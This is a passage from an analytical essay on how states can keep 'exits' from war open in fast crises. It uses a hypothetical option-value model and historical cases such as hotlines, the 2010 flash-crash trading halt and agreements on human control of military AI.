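Suppose that attacking Belden today is worth 10 to Arvia. If Arvia waits a day, there is a 40 percent chance of a settlement worth 40. Otherwise it attacks tomorrow, which is worth only 2 because the defenders have had time to dig in. Waiting is worth 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 2, or 17.2, so Arvia should wait. It should wait whenever the chance of a settlement is above 21 percent.

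This depends on Arvia finding out during the day whether Belden will settle. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the 1974 model as a comparison between choosing after the facts are in and choosing before. In Arvia's case, the option value is

E[max(S, A)] − max(E[S], E[A])

S is what Arvia gets by holding out for a settlement, A is what it gets from a late attack, and E means the average over everything that might happen. Suppose holding out is worth −30 if Belden turns out not to want a settlement, because Belden then attacks first. If Arvia had to commit today to one course for tomorrow, holding out would be worth −2 on average and a late attack 2. If it can choose tomorrow, knowing Belden's answer, it gets 17.2 on average. The option value is the difference between 17.2 and 2, which is 15.2. If Arvia expected to learn nothing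 by waiting, it should attack today, which is worth 10. The OECD similarly defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Economists who study investment use "option value" for a slightly different quantity, which here is the 7.2 that Arvia gains by waiting instead of attacking. Fisher argued that the two measures were equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows that they differ. The 15.2 is the value of learning to somebody who is already waiting, and the 7.2 is the net value of waiting. A minister needs the 7.2 to decide whether to wait and the 15.2 to decide how much to spend on finding out Belden's intentions.

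Even if Belden is willing to settle, Arvia has to use the exit before it closes. In the race model, leaders had a 0.85 chance of using an exit in a slow crisis and a 0.29 chance when the exit closed ten times faster and nothing else sped up. Multiplying the 40 percent by 0.85 gives a 34 percent chance of a settlement, which makes waiting worth 14.9, still better than attacking. Multiplying it by 0.29 gives less than 12 percent, which makes waiting worth only 6.4. Arvia does better by attacking unless it has at least a 53 percent chance of using the exit in time.

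Leaders who expect to miss exits may therefore have good reason to close them. This is worse than a late telegram, because Arvia attacks before anyone has missed an exit. Belden may foresee the attack, which would give it less reason to send an offer and more reason to strike first.

The comparison with forests omits the risk that Belden will attack while Arvia waits. Nobody else was about to cut the trees down while planners in Paris decided. If being attacked is worth −30, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the chance of an attack during the day exceeds about 15 percent. The economists' result is also most reliable for all-or-nothing decisions. If a government can commit itself by degrees, for example by sending one of six brigades to the river, expecting to learn more does not always mean it should commit less.

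Arvia's decision also depends on how quickly its own attack loses value. If attacking tomorrow were worth 9 instead of 2, Arvia should wait whenever the chance of a settlement is above about 3 percent. Trump faced the opposite situation in February 2026, when Iran's leaders were due to meet above ground on a particular morning. A government can wait more easily if its forces will be able to fight almost as well next week, even if those forces do nothing to speed up diplomacy.

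### How much each remedy helps

Governments have tried to protect exits by recognising offers sooner, delaying closure, and acting faster on decisions to stop. The race model gives a rough idea of how these approaches compare. In the model's fast crisis, an exit stays open for 4.8 hours on average, and leaders take six hours on average to recognise it and two more to act.

| Change to the fast crisis | Chance of using the exit | Value of waiting |
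|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 6.4 |
| Action delay halved | 0.36 | 7.5 |
| Recognition time halved | 0.41 | 8.2 |
| Time to closure doubled | 0.50 | 9.6 |
| Recognition time halved and time to closure doubled | 0.62 | 11.4 |
| All three changes | 0.69 | 12.5 |

Delaying closure does the most good, because it leaves more time to recognise the exit and to get the order out. But Arvia can get 10 by attacking, so no single one of these changes would persuade it to wait. A government that installs only a hotline might see no difference in its own behaviour and conclude that hotlines don't work. The numbers are invented, and real ministers don't have an exact threshold of 0.53 for choosing peace over war. But the remedies support each other, so it would be a mistake to judge each one on its own.

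### Hotlines and notification centres

Washington and Moscow first used their hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, and President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the fighting. He used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to help the ship. The Soviet government could otherwise have taken them for an American attack on Egypt.

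In the early 1980s, Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner wanted something more routine. According to the Stanley Center (2023), their report proposed that the superpowers voluntarily exchange information about actions the other side might misinterpret. The resulting Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in 1988. The U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* describes an office where watch officers translate and send notices in six languages at any hour. Most of the notices are routine, partly by design. Gamberini (2024), in *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, lists missile launches, the destruction of chemical weapons and cyber incidents among their subjects.

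According to TIME, the attack on the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 cut the normal military links with Russia just as the United States was raising its forces to DEFCON 3, a heightened state of alert. The American centre's line still worked, and Washington used it to tell the Russian defence ministry that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser, later recalled that when she told Vladimir Putin about the alert by telephone, he already knew and had stood his own forces down.

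A government planning a surprise attack would be willing to send the same message, so by Kydd's standard it was weak evidence of good intentions. The line made it quick to explain why the Americans were on alert, and the explanation was believable because anyone in Moscow with a television could see the pictures of New York.

In November 2024, Russia used the centres to warn the United States before it fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. According to the Kremlin, the notice went out half an hour before the launch. Williams and Adamopoulos take this as evidence that the centres are valuable even between governments that agree on very little. With that much notice, American officers could interpret the launch correctly from the first minute.

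Such channels depend on political agreements that can lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, required many of the routine notices between the two centres. Russia stopped sending them in 2023, when it suspended its participation, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked, but saw little agreement on what should come next. A separate 1988 agreement covers notice of long-range missile launches.

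Hotlines most often fail because one side doesn't answer. They shorten recognition time only if the people at both ends want to be understood. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. North Korea stopped answering its lines to South Korea that April. When India launched a missile by accident in 2022, it didn't use its military hotline to Pakistan. In May 2025, the two countries' generals had a working line for three days before both governments wanted to stop fighting.

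China and the United States have been trying to improve their own channels. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that after a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Their officers met on 2 and 3 November. According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they agreed that practical measures were important and discussed additional channels. In Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), China's defence ministry described the meeting as an exchange of views on how to carry out what the two presidents had agreed. Neither account mentions a new line. Williams and Adamopoulos suggest that China could join the existing Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

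The September summit also produced a plan for a separate channel for AI incidents, which both governments announced in nearly the same words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, was still describing the channel as a plan, and said it was meant to give rapid warning of serious incidents (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). If it works, it could help most with accidents like India's missile, where the government responsible knows at once what has happened and the other has to guess.

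### Five seconds in Chicago

The best-documented pause in a very fast interaction took place during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. In a joint report that September, the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the fall in prices to a program that sold a large number of E-Mini contracts without regard to price. These contracts are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. High-frequency traders bought some of them and then began trading them rapidly back and forth. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The regulators found that selling pressure eased and buyers came back during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

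The market might have recovered without the halt, and there is no way to test this. But five seconds was evidently long enough to matter, because some buyers wanted the contracts at that price and needed only a moment to bid. Those buyers gave sellers an exit, and the pause made it usable. The pause would not have helped if nobody had wanted to buy.

The halt applied to one contract on one exchange, and it did not stop prices falling in other markets, even though they were all under the same set of regulators and the same legal system. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes afterwards, and some briefly traded at a penny.

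Rival states have no authority above them that can call a halt, as an exchange can for traders. Traders accept the exchange's rules before they start, so none of them has to trust another to stop. If Arvia stops firing, it has only Belden's word that Belden will stop too, and checking may take hours, during which Arvia is exposed if Belden keeps firing. Even when both sides pause, they seldom benefit equally, since one is usually waiting for reinforcements.

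A mutual pause would still help a lot if governments can arrange one. Suppose Arvia and Belden agree at the start of the fast crisis to do nothing irreversible for six hours, and the exit begins to close at its usual rate only after that. The chance of using the exit rises from 0.29 to 0.71. A pause of three hours would be just long enough to make waiting better than attacking.

Governments can also keep an exit open longer, without the other side's consent, by choosing steps they can reverse. France kept its troops ten kilometres from the German frontier in 1914, and Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike. Both steps bought time for a decision, though France's did not prevent war. But a step that is easy to reverse is also weak evidence of sincerity, so a government has to decide whether it needs time or credibility more.

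### Being ready to stop

On 11 November 1918 the delegates at Compiègne signed the armistice shortly after five in the morning, and it took effect at eleven. The interval gave headquarters time to reach the troops, but some commanders kept attacking, and more than 2,000 men died on the last day of the war. In 2025 Indian and Pakistani generals allowed 85 minutes between agreeing to a ceasefire and starting it. Telephones and radios explain much of the difference, but a shorter interval also requires officers to know what to do when the order arrives.

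Much of the action delay comes from drafting and approval. Kennedy cut the drafting time in 1962 by having a public appeal from the United Nations ready in case he needed it. In July 1914, no government had worked out the terms of a settlement between Austria and Serbia, so even if Austrian leaders had been willing to settle, they would have had to draft the terms from scratch.

An order to stop can be given sooner if it needs only one official's approval. Suppose an order to hold fire needs the consent of three officials in turn, and each takes forty minutes on average to reach and persuade. The order then takes two hours on average. If any one of the three can give it, and all three hear of the problem at once, the first will act after about thirteen minutes on average, assuming their response times vary as recognition times do in the race model. Many organisations let any worker stop a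 production line but only a manager restart it, and armed forces could apply the same rule to a bombardment.

Letting any one of three officials call off an operation would also help enemies. If each official independently has a 2 percent chance of wrongly calling off a necessary operation, through panic or a forged message, the chance that at least one will do so is about 6 percent. Requiring all three to agree would reduce the chance of a wrongful cancellation to less than one in 100,000. A country can accept the looser rule for attacks it could resume an hour later, but using it for air defence would be unwise.

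### Keeping people in the decision

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Horowitz regards the agreement with China as a sign that even rivals share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war. He also cites a broader American declaration on responsible military use of AI, which sixty countries have endorsed.

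Trump and Xi went further in one respect when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That covers conventional war as well as nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control", and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the promise would work. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

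The word "launched" in Bessent's sentence matters most for exits, because a general who approves an operation at eight in the morning has satisfied the sentence even if software then chooses every reply until midnight. Belden's offer arrives at noon, when software would be choosing the reply. A promise about who starts a war protects very few exits unless somebody also has the time, information and authority to stop the war. The promise is still worth having, because a person who must approve an attack can refuse, as long as she has more than a few seconds to consider it.

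Requiring human approval is also risky when weapons are already in the air. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have less than a minute, and a captain who insists on approving each interception may lose the ship. A government could let machines shoot at incoming missiles but require a person's approval before firing at the place they came from. This would be a sensible compromise, though an automated defence can also misidentify an airliner as a missile.

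Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, in which governments would share information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning. He models it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and to meet every year to discuss complaints. The 1972 agreement did not prevent deliberate clashes. In February 1988, two Soviet warships rammed two American warships that had entered Black Sea waters the Soviet Union claimed. But both navies understood what the Soviets meant by the collision, and nobody fired.

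The agreement on autonomous systems was still only a proposal when Horowitz published his article in spring 2026. The planned American and Chinese channel for AI incidents would serve part of the same purpose. It would carry warnings after something had gone wrong, whereas Horowitz wants governments to explain beforehand what their machines are likely to do. In the CSIS wargames, players who knew less about the other side's AI chose more aggressive attacks, which suggests that advance explanations might be more useful than warnings, though armed forces will also be more reluctant to give them.

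### The case against easy exits

An opponent who knows that Arvia will wait can take advantage of it. In the first example, Belden can keep Arvia from attacking without settling, as long as Arvia puts the chance of a settlement above 21 percent. If Belden never meant to settle, every hour of hopeful talk brings it closer to the point where an Arvian attack is worth 2 instead of 10. American officials believed that Iran was doing this in February 2026. A deadline known only to Arvia would limit the loss, but it could easily produce an unnoticed closure.

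Easy exits may also encourage governments to start more crises. American officials report that their Chinese counterparts have compared crisis hotlines to seat belts that tempt a driver to speed. China worries that American ships and aircraft will come closer to its coast if their commanders are confident that a phone call can resolve any incident. The objection is reasonable, and estimates by Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco give it some support. They found that making retreat more damaging for one country made disputes rarer in two-thirds of pairs of countries.

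Whether better exits reduce the overall risk of war depends on how many more crises governments would risk because of them. Suppose there is one crisis a year, with a 5 percent chance of war. If better exits cut that chance to 1 percent, the yearly risk falls unless there are more than about five crises a year. A hotline seems unlikely to cause a fivefold increase. Seat belts, similarly, don't appear to make drivers crash so much more often that they cause more deaths than they prevent. A smaller improvement could easily backfire, though. If better exits cut the chance of war only from 5 percent to 4, having six crises in the time of four would raise the overall risk.

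The objection is also stronger against some remedies than others. A hotline should weaken Arvia's threats very little, because learning sooner that Belden is sincere doesn't make Arvia any readier to accept bad terms. A face-saving formula weakens them more, because a threat is less believable when backing down is painless. Kennedy avoided this problem by keeping his concession on the Turkish missiles secret. Khrushchev could use the exit, but observers couldn't conclude that threatening the United States worked. However, the other side can't easily enforce secret terms.

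Pauses carry the most direct military risk, because they give an attacker time. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, asked for permission to strike first against an attack he expected that day. The prime minister, Golda Meir, refused, mainly because she thought Israel would need American help and might not get it if Israel appeared to have started the war. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two that afternoon, and Israel lost ground and many soldiers in the first days. Waiting could not preserve an exit from war, because both Arab governments had already decided to fight, but it kept open the option of American help. About a week later, the United States began a large airlift of arms. Nobody knows whether it would have done so if Israel had struck first.
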